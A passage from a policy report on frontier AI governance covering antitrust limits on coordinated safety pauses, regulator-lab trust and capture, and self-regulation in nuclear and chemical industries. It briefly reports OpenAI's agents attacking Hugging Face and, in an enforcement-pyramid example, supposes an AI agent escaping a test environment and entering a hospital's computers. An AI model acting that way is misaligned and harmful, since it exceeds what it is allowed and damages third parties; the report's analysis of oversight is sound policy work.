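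*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too, until safety precautions are in place. Felstead compares four versions of this plan. There is little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but considerable risk if the labs sign a contract with each other. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, so the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

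To make a pause work, labs need a clear promise, a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. These also make the pause easier to challenge in court, because a prosecutor could use each of them as evidence of an agreement. Successful cartels need the same things, which is why Green and Porter's model of cartels also applies to labs that punish each other for suspected breaches.

### Engineers, carmakers and the safety defence

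The closest precedent for a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethical code barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

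The precedent is a serious problem for the labs because it limits what they could argue even under the rule of reason. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that the engineers banned price bids on every project, however harmless, while a pause could apply only to a model that had failed a test. They could also argue that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, which benefits the market itself. Still, the claim that labs had to stop competing because competition was unsafe is very close to the engineers' argument.

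The other two precedents concern carmakers that cooperated on pollution. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had agreed to work together on pollution controls and share their patents on them. The government claimed that they had used this agreement to delay the controls, since no company had to fear that a rival would install a better device first. The companies denied it and settled later that year, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

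In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three could exceed the legal standard, but between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid so that none would compete by doing so. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a standard design for the opening through which drivers fill the tank.

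These carmakers agreed to do less for the public, whereas labs that paced their development would be trying to protect it. But the cases suggest that a common release standard should set a minimum for every lab and leave each free to do more. A lab that wants to test for three months when the standard requires one should not need its rivals' permission. The 1969 case is also a warning about sharing safety research too completely, because a lab that must give every improvement to its rivals has less reason to pay for one.

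A US waiver would not protect a lab from EU or UK competition law. The acting head of the European Commission's competition department said in March 2026 that the department could pursue collusion through pricing software without proving a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough. But EU law exempts some agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. UK law has a similar exemption, and the British regulator has offered informal advice to companies that want to cooperate on environmental goals. Neither system has the treble damages of US law, though fines can be very large.

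### Ways to cooperate within the law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason. If the partners have notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $300 million in the example above instead of $900 million. Organisations that write technical standards get similar protection. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause, though it could cover a joint testing laboratory. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes that Congress extend the Act to pauses that respond to specific dangers, as long as the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

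Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A lab can therefore rely on a letter only as long as the department's view stays the same, and the letter does not stop customers or states from suing. A letter would probably still be valuable for a lab that wants to share incident reports, because that plan is low-risk to begin with.

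Government could write the release standards itself or supervise the labs as they write them. Informal approval is not enough, though. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity. Similarly, President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would not protect a side deal on launch dates. The Accord itself seems fairly safe, because it concerns each company's own controls and doesn't limit anyone's output.

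Legislation is the most secure route but also the slowest. Rivals can at least lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the proposed law would reduce competition.

Until Congress acts, a lab can announce a slowdown in public and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run. The legal risk is lowest if the delay is unconditional. A lab that says "we will wait two months if our rivals do" is closer to making an offer. In 2006, the FTC accused Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. That case was about prices, and a public offer to delay a dangerous model would be easier to defend. Still, conditional promises, which could solve a stag hunt, are legally riskier than going first.

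### What did Amodei ask for in September 2026?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed limits that could cover the computing power labs use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. He accepted that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. His most specific request was that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

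This request is narrower than his plan. A waiver for conversations would let labs discuss how fast to go, but they would need further protection to agree on a limit. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

The first official response was hostile. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said the government was considering whether to update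 its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier lab that asked for a meeting would get one. None had, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

Neither agency appears to have issued a waiver or the updated guidance by early December. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as mainly a reminder of companies' duties under current law. No court seems to have ruled on a safety pause, and courts rarely give advice before there is a dispute.

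US Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy models (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). As described, it would reduce the risk for the second row of the table but not the fourth. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have resisted the broader idea of an antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

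### Do labs need a safe harbour?

Felstead argues for clearer rules because uncertainty is enough to discourage safety cooperation, even if the cooperation is legal. Suppose that exchanging test results is worth $5 million to a lab, but its lawyers see a 1 per cent chance of a $900 million judgment. The expected cost is $9 million, so the lab declines, even though the exchange would probably have been lawful and might have prevented an accident. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which made such estimates harder. They have since opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines. New guidance would not bind the courts, but judges might find it persuasive.

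Others think the present law is good enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that genuine work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of unnamed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Some thought existing principles were sufficient. The most common view was that labs needed no exemption but that guidance would help.

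One of the Chamber's experts made a strong argument that safety should not excuse a loss of competition, because antitrust agencies have no expertise in weighing the two. The expert added that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse, companies would ask them to accept other social goals too. Another expert pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. These arguments count against a general safety defence, but much less against guidance that lists what labs may share.

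### Is pacing a cartel?

The harshest critics think the labs want an exemption for financial gain. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives a possible motive. Frontier labs spend enormous sums to keep up with each other, and OpenAI's losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026. If all the labs slowed down, each could spend less without fear of falling behind. For example, if three labs each cut their training budgets from $10 billion to $6 billion, each would save $4 billion and their relative positions would stay the same.

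The article also compares Amodei's plan to the American railways' support for publishing freight rates. Published rates helped customers compare prices, but they also helped the railways catch cartel members that offered secret discounts. Verifying a safety pact could help a cartel in the same way.

This argument exposes a gap in the earlier sections' game theory, which counted only the labs' payoffs. Cooperation that benefits both labs can harm their customers. But a financial motive does not show that the danger is imaginary. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and a lab can want both to prevent another attack and to spend less. Anthropic also decided to delay a training run without any agreement, which fits the cartel theory poorly because a cartel member gains from a limit only when its rivals accept it too.

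The terms of a pact would be better evidence than its proposers' motives. A pause that begins with a failed test and ends when the developer has fixed the problem is easier to justify than one with no end date. The labs should publish the agreement and keep prices, customers and launch plans out of their discussions. A government could also require them to spend on safety research whatever they save during a pause. A lab that wanted the pause only to cut its costs would then have little reason to sign.

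### Is the law an obstacle or an excuse?

Labs worried about antitrust law well before the events of 2026. In 2024, before Amodei's essay, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests that legal fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, though both also had commercial secrets to protect. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that his division monitored collaboration between AI companies and that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

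There is better evidence that the law does not stop labs from talking about safety. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver. The business review programme had been open for ten weeks when Woodward said no lab had asked to see him. A lab that thought the law was the main obstacle would probably have applied by then.

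Competition law therefore gives a lab a good reason to refuse to sign a joint limit on training, but a weak one to withhold an incident report. It gives no reason to skip tests, underfund a safety team or keep evaluators out, since a lab can test its models, fund safety work properly and admit evaluators without agreeing on anything with a rival.

A waiver would not be enough to produce a pause either. In 2023 an open letter asked every lab to stop its largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead's own explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow, and a waiver would not remove that doubt. The labs could show that the law is holding them back by drafting the pact they would sign, with its tests, limits and inspectors, and sending it to the Justice Department for review.

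## How do labs and regulators come to trust each other, and when does trust become capture?

A lab that sends a draft pact to the Justice Department shows officials plans that they could leak or use against it. Officials also take a risk when they rely on what the lab tells them. Both sides gain if the lab reports problems early and the regulator responds reasonably, but either can take advantage of the other's openness. Officials can also become too trusting. If they come to see everything as the companies do, they may stop protecting the public, which is one form of regulatory capture.

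### The regulator's dilemma

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) treats enforcement as a repeated game between an agency and a firm. The agency can be flexible or enforce every rule strictly, and the firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The table shows Scholz's example of a factory that has to reduce its pollution. He loosely based the outcomes where both sides cooperate or both fight on real cases in California, and made up the other two.

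| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons less pollution, costing the firm $2 million a year | 125 tons less, costing $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons less, costing $1 million | 75 tons less, costing $3 million |

If the agency is flexible, the firm saves $1 million by cheating. If the firm cooperates, the agency can cut pollution by another 25 tons by also demanding the legally required equipment. When both sides protect themselves, they get less pollution control at a higher cost than if they had cooperated.

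Scholz's solution is for the agency to play tit for tat with each firm, being strict with those that evaded the rules last time and flexible with the rest. As with rival labs, this works only if the firm cares enough about future rounds.

Flexibility can benefit the public as well as the firm. One California manufacturer convinced its local air pollution agency that a thicker oil would reduce emissions more than the scrubber the law required, and saved millions of dollars. Similarly, an AI regulator might let a lab replace a required test with a better one that did not exist when officials wrote the rule.

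The regulator can break trust too. Suppose a lab promptly reports that one of its agents escaped from a test environment, and describes several small mistakes by its staff. If the regulator fines the lab for each mistake, other labs will learn to consult lawyers before reporting incidents. Scholz notes that agencies under public pressure after a disaster tend to crack down on every firm, including those that cooperated. A careful lab's good record would then be of little help when the lab needed it most.

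Leniency towards cheats can also discourage other firms from complying. Scholz quotes an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles estimated that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule and 5 per cent will always break it. The other 75 per cent will probably obey, but only if they believe the government will punish the 5 per cent. There are too few frontier labs for these percentages to mean much, but a regulator that ignored one lab's repeated evasions could still lose the cooperation of the others.

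Tit for tat also requires the regulator to know what each firm did. In the early 1980s, the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy division had one for every 63. AI regulators have far fewer companies to watch, but a new AI model is much harder to inspect than a dairy.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite developed tit for tat into a practical method they call the enforcement pyramid. Regulators start at the wide base with persuasion, move up to harsher measures only if persuasion fails, and move back down when the firm's conduct improves. Most cases should end near the base.

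Suppose a lab has to report serious incidents within 15 days, California's usual deadline for frontier developers. The table shows how a regulator with a full set of powers might respond as the lab's behavior gets worse.

| What the lab does | How the regulator responds |
|---|---|
| Reports on day 25 that an agent escaped from a test environment | Calls the lab, asks what went wrong and agrees on a named person to report in future |
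| Reports the next incident late too | Sends a written warning and requires an outside review of the lab's reporting |
| Leaves out of its third report that an agent entered a hospital's computers | Fines the lab and publishes the reason |
| Refuses to hand over the agent's logs | Bars the model from using the internet until the regulator has seen them |
| Ignores the restriction | Orders the lab to withdraw the model |

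If the lab hands over the logs after the fourth step and they show that it has fixed the problem, the regulator should lift the restriction. After a year of prompt reports, the regulator could go back to dealing with minor lapses by phone. Keeping the restriction as a punishment would take away much of the lab's reason to improve.

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators can be gentler when firms know that the regulators have severe powers in reserve. Intermediate measures matter too. If a regulator could only make a phone call or ban a model, a lab would rightly doubt that the regulator would ban a model with millions of users over a late report.

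An enforcement pyramid gives a company several chances, but a single release might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so regulators have good reason to start higher up when the danger is severe. A regulator could respond to late paperwork with a phone call but immediately restrict a model that had broken into a hospital's computer systems. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably agree, since they say the best strategy depends on the circumstances.

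They also propose a middle way between self-regulation and detailed government rules, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them and the government enforces them if the firm doesn't. Frontier labs have already written safety frameworks, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own. But no official has to approve the framework first, so a lab can lower its legal risk by promising less.

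### Does trusting a company make it behave better?

The best-known evidence that trust can improve compliance comes from Australian nursing homes. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai examined whether companies exploit a regulator's trust or respond with goodwill, using government quality-of-care inspections of 410 homes and interviews with the homes' directors. Compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite and Makkai therefore recommend that regulators start with dialogue and trust, and escalate when a company abuses that trust.

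The measure of compliance was unusually reliable. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) reports agreement between separate raters of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and a correlation of 0.88 between the inspectors' ratings and the homes' own. Collecting data in two waves also made it possible to look at how compliance changed.

But the homes were not randomly assigned to trusting or distrustful inspectors. Inspectors intervened more in homes they considered untrustworthy, so well-run homes may have been more likely both to be trusted and to improve. Inspectors who trusted a manager might also have rated the home more generously. And nursing homes are small organisations where inspectors can often see or smell failures, whereas a lab's failures may be hidden in millions of lines of logs.

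Related studies of the same 410 homes suggest that trust worked best when inspectors were well informed. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994) found that poor homes typically lacked openness, and that information from open homes helped inspectors improve care. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai found some evidence that managers complied more when they expected inspectors to detect violations, but no such evidence for the likelihood or severity of punishment, though the range of penalties was narrow. Other research on Australian homes found that tolerant inspectors got worse results than inspectors who clearly disapproved of violations but did not treat managers as outcasts.

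This suggests that an AI regulator should treat a lab's staff with respect while checking what they say. An official can ask to see the logs without implying that the lab is lying, especially if officials ask every lab for the same logs.

### When familiarity softens enforcement

The sociologist Donald Black predicted that people are less likely to use formal penalties against those they are close to. Grabosky and Braithwaite tested this idea of "relational distance" in *Of Manners Gentle* (1986). They interviewed senior officials at 96 Australian agencies that regulated business and counted the convictions each agency won in the roughly three years to mid-1984.

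| Type of agency | Median number of convictions |
|---|---|
| Regulates 50 companies or fewer | 0 |
| Regulates more than 1,000 companies | 30.5 |
| Same inspectors regularly see the same companies | 0.5 |
| No continuing relationship between inspectors and companies | 15 |
| Regulates a single industry | 2.5 |
| Regulates several industries | 10.5 |
| More than half of inspectors come from the industry | 1.5 |
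| Fewer than a quarter of inspectors come from the industry | 10 |

All four comparisons fit Black's prediction, but three weakened or disappeared under further analysis. The difference in the last two rows disappeared once Grabosky and Braithwaite allowed for the size of the agency. When they also allowed for the size of the companies, the gap between single-industry agencies and the others shrank considerably, because many single-industry agencies mainly regulated large companies. The effect of frequent contact disappeared, although it was hard to separate from the effect of company size. All 16 agencies that mainly regulated large companies had inspectors in frequent contact with them, and these agencies hardly ever prosecuted. Among the other agencies, the median was 35.5 convictions per 100 staff for those with frequent contact and 37 for those without.

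Australia's central bank never prosecuted the banks it supervised, perhaps because its officials knew the bankers well, because the banks were powerful, or both. Grabosky and Braithwaite found a more robust link between regulating fewer companies and winning fewer convictions, which remained after they allowed for company size.

A low number of convictions does not necessarily mean that an agency is failing, because inspectors who know a company well may be able to persuade it to fix a problem without going to court. Grabosky and Braithwaite make no judgement about whether closeness is good or bad. Since their study measured enforcement and the nursing-home study measured compliance, close relationships may both reduce prosecutions and improve behaviour.

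Still, the results are a warning for AI. A regulator of frontier labs deals with a few very large companies in a single industry, and its staff talk to the same people every month. In Australia, agencies like this were the least likely to prosecute. Sixty per cent of the agencies thought that large companies were more law-abiding than small ones, and only 3 per cent thought the opposite. An AI regulator could easily make the same assumption about a famous lab with a large safety team, and spend its time on small developers.

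Large companies are also expensive to fight. Only one of the agencies, the Trade Practices Commission, had a clear policy of prioritising offences by big business. It lost a case against Australia's largest transport companies and decided not to appeal, because the legal costs exceeded its annual budget.

### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies may each gain millions from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, his followers fear that regulation ends up worse than the problem it was meant to solve. The Tobin Project, an American research organisation, replies that capture is not always so harmful, and points out that regulation has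 helped clean up air and water and make food and roads safer.

Scholz's pollution example shows how capture can happen without bribery. If being lenient wins the agency political support that it values more than a 25-ton reduction in pollution, it will be lenient whatever the firm does, and the firm will do best to evade the rules. A government that depends on AI labs for economic growth or military technology could have a similar reason to overlook their mistakes. Conversely, if an agency fears bad publicity so much that it is always strict, a lab gains nothing by cooperating with it.

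Officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, which Makkai and Braithwaite first published in 1992, used data from Australian nursing-home inspectors to distinguish three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with companies' particular difficulties, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two forms, but having worked in it before did not.

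The inspectors may not have acted on these attitudes. But if the results also apply to AI, a government should worry at least as much about where its testers want to work next as about where they used to work. This is convenient, since governments can hardly test frontier models without hiring people from the labs. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute could require testers to wait a year before joining a lab whose models they had examined, though it might have to pay them for that year to recruit good people.

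The legal scholar James Kwak describes a subtler problem called cultural capture, in which regulators take positions that favour the industry. He told ProMarket that it is more an outcome than a strategy. AI regulators and lab researchers often read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so they may overlook the same dangers without anyone trying to influence them.

Enforcement can be weak even when regulators and the regulated don't have a good relationship. Braithwaite and colleagues describe an American nursing home where residents received sleeping pills at eight in the morning. Regulators had ordered the home to set goals in residents' care plans, so the staff wrote goals that were easy to meet, such as smoking in one's room only three days a week. The inspectors believed that the home should probably close, but they took little action because a lawyer had recently given them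 a hard time in another case and they didn't want to go through it again. A lab could similarly satisfy a testing rule with tests that every model passes, and rely on its lawyers to discourage questions.

### Bringing in a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators and companies to cooperate, but they recognise that cooperation can also lead to capture and corruption. Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to add a citizens' group to the relationship. The group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the company and have the same right to take the company to court. If officials failed to act on a serious breach, the group could expose or prosecute it. The company would then gain less by winning over the regulator, because it would have to win over the group as well.

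The group would not have to oppose every concession. Ayres and Braithwaite think some forms of capture are beneficial. A group that cared about results might agree that a thicker oil was better than a scrubber. A company could also capture the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite suggest letting other groups compete for its place.

For AI, the third party could be a consumer organisation, a union or an association of hospitals that use the models. The main difficulty is secrecy. A report on how a model helps people make biological weapons should not go to every member of a consumer group. Instead, a few members with security clearance could read it and, if they disagreed with the regulator's decision, say so publicly without revealing the technical reasons. Labs might still be less candid with a third party present, and the case for tripartism is largely theoretical. Governments should therefore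 try it first with incident reports that contain few secrets.

The independent evaluators that labs admit are only a partial substitute, because a citizens' group with legal rights could stay without the lab's permission.

### What labs and governments can withhold from each other

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by agreement with the labs, and neither can force a lab to hand over a model or stop a release. But the European Union's AI Office and some American states can use legal penalties.

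| Public body | What a lab can withhold | What the public body can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Access before release, time to test, and versions without safeguards | Free expert testing and a good report |
| US CAISI | The same | Free expert testing and government knowledge about security threats |
| EU AI Office | Early warnings and any help that the law does not require | Informal guidance, patience and, in the worst case, permission to sell the model in the EU |
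| California | Candour beyond the required reports | Leniency over penalties |

The British institute and CAISI are therefore limited to the base of the pyramid. California can go further, but the maximum penalty under its frontier AI law is $1 million per violation. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that in about 26 minutes. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the same lab, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

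The EU started with persuasion. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but it could not enforce them until August 2026. The European Commission said that during the first year it would treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet fully carried it out. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but the Act applies to both companies, so not signing the full code mainly lost them some of the Commission's goodwill.

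Labs have been slow to give governments voluntary access. Several agreed at a British summit in November 2023 that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute anything close to such access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and both governments tested new models from the two labs later that year. But Google later told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after releasing the model in March 2025.

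If a lab sends a model late or not at all, the institutes can do little except say publicly that they have not tested it. This threat would be more effective if they published a list of every major release, with the date they received the model and how long they had to test it. Customers and legislators could then see which labs were keeping their word. The institutes may be reluctant because a lab that looked bad on the list could stop cooperating altogether.

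### Australia, the Pentagon and the FTC

In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had been slow to tell the Australian government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia had reason to feel let down. Even without a specific agreement, a government can reasonably expect a company to tell it quickly about an incident involving its health system, because its staff can't check their records for damage until they know about it. Acknowledging the delay was a first step, but a written promise to notify any affected government within a fixed number of hours would be a stronger remedy. Australia could then judge OpenAI by whether it kept that promise the next time.

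Anthropic and the US Department of Defense each accused the other of overstepping in their dispute over Anthropic's Claude models. The department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, arguing that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for suppliers that might help a foreign enemy.

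On Hawley's account of trust, Anthropic could reasonably feel betrayed if the department had accepted the restrictions and then punished the company for keeping them. The department could reasonably refuse to renew the contract and buy from someone else, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. The government moved from negotiation almost straight to the top of the pyramid.

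Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Amodei and Trump both signed the White House Accord in September, which showed that the two sides could still work together. However, the Accord concerns companies' internal controls and does not settle who decides how the military may use a model.

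The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry puts a more ordinary strain on trust. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. An investigation does not mean that anyone broke the law, and the labs had no reason to expect the agency to leave them alone, so there is no breach of trust to repair yet. The inquiry is also easier to see as neutral than the action against Anthropic because it covers the whole industry. Trust will depend on whether the agency treats similar conduct at different labs the same way, and whether the labs answer its questions fully.

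### Why labs doubt governments

Labs have three main reasons to be wary of public testers and regulators. Officials might lack the skill to understand a model, fail to protect its secrets, or use what they learn for political purposes.

Doubts about competence have eased the most, at least for the testing institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and Anthropic changed some of its safeguards after both institutes tested them. Much as in the nursing homes, the labs learned something useful by being open. However, the institutes have less experience judging whether a model is safe enough to release than finding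 flaws.

To protect their secrets, labs usually keep a model on their own computers and let officials test it remotely. They can give an institute more access as they come to trust it. OpenAI, for example, has given the British institute versions of its models without some of their safeguards. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee across a government than within a single institute. A lab that reports an accident to one agency may worry that another will use the report in an antitrust case. Each agency could reduce this worry by stating in advance which other agencies will see a report and for what purposes.

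Political neutrality is the hardest to establish. The American institute kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic after Trump replaced Biden in 2025, although the new administration renamed it without the word "safety". This was some evidence that a technical relationship could survive a change of government. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic was evidence in the other direction, because a lab that disagrees with one part of the government cannot be sure that the rest will ignore the dispute. Published rules and a right of appeal would help more than friendly officials, who may leave after the next election.

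The testing institutes hire people from the industry, keep its secrets and have no power to punish it. These features have reassured labs, but they would worry someone who studies regulatory capture. To guard against capture without losing the labs' trust, governments could leave testing to the institutes and give enforcement to a separate agency whose staff do not work with the labs every day. They would also need a clear rule about what the institutes must report to that agency. An institute could keep ordinary flaws confidential as long as the lab fixed them by an agreed date. It would have to tell the agency if a lab hid a serious incident or released a model that it knew was dangerous, and every lab would know this before it let the testers in.

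## How have rivals in other dangerous industries kept common safety standards?

Companies in other dangerous industries have set safety standards for one another, usually because they feared that one company's disaster would turn the public against them all. Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that people considered unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

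The table compares four cases. American nuclear and chemical companies set up programmes to regulate themselves after major accidents. NASA, the American space agency, collects reports of mistakes from pilots and others in aviation. Companies that synthesise DNA to order check whether customers are trying to buy parts of a dangerous virus.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation | DNA synthesis |
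|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance? | Staff from other nuclear companies and, separately, the regulator | Each company checked itself until outside certification became compulsory in 2005 | The regulator, while NASA only reads reports | Mostly each company itself |
| Who can punish? | The regulator, and an insurer that charges weak plants more | The trade association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 | The regulator | The industry group can expel a company, which can go on selling |
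| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes, especially after the Bhopal disaster | To some extent | Probably, though no known attack has tested this |
| What can outsiders see? | The regulator's findings, but not the industry's own ratings | Each plant's toxic emissions | Reports with the names removed | The screening rules and a list of members |

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

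In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry then formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel that President Carter had set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes INPO's founding chairman on why companies licensed to run reactors needed it: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

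Federal law also gives the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to inspect each plant. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other nuclear companies, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public does not see the rating, so the staff can admit weaknesses without the press reporting them. But according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the companies' chief executives attend a closed session every year that ranks the plants from best to worst. An executive whose plant comes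 last has to face peers whose companies would help pay for an accident there.

INPO cannot fine a plant or close it, but a bad rating can raise the owner's insurance premiums because the companies' mutual insurer considers ratings when it sets them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can order a plant to shut down. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown. This arrangement resembles the enforcement pyramid, with the industry doing much of the persuading at the base.

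Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, had criticised for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management, and the company's two top executives left early the next year.

American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000. By the industry's own figures, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, but by the late 1990s many went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, treats this period as a surprising success for self-regulation.

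It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* notes that the accident also led to more regulation and stricter enforcement. The owners also had a financial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Almost every company joined INPO at once, so researchers have no group of non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this is a common problem in industries with few firms.

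INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid in one place, down to a thin lining. Greenpeace cited this near miss and INPO's lack of public transparency when it argued against copying the institute in the oil industry.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. To see whether the disaster made investors more nervous about smaller accidents at American chemical plants, Barnett and King tracked the share prices of other chemical companies for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. The average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1 per cent after it.

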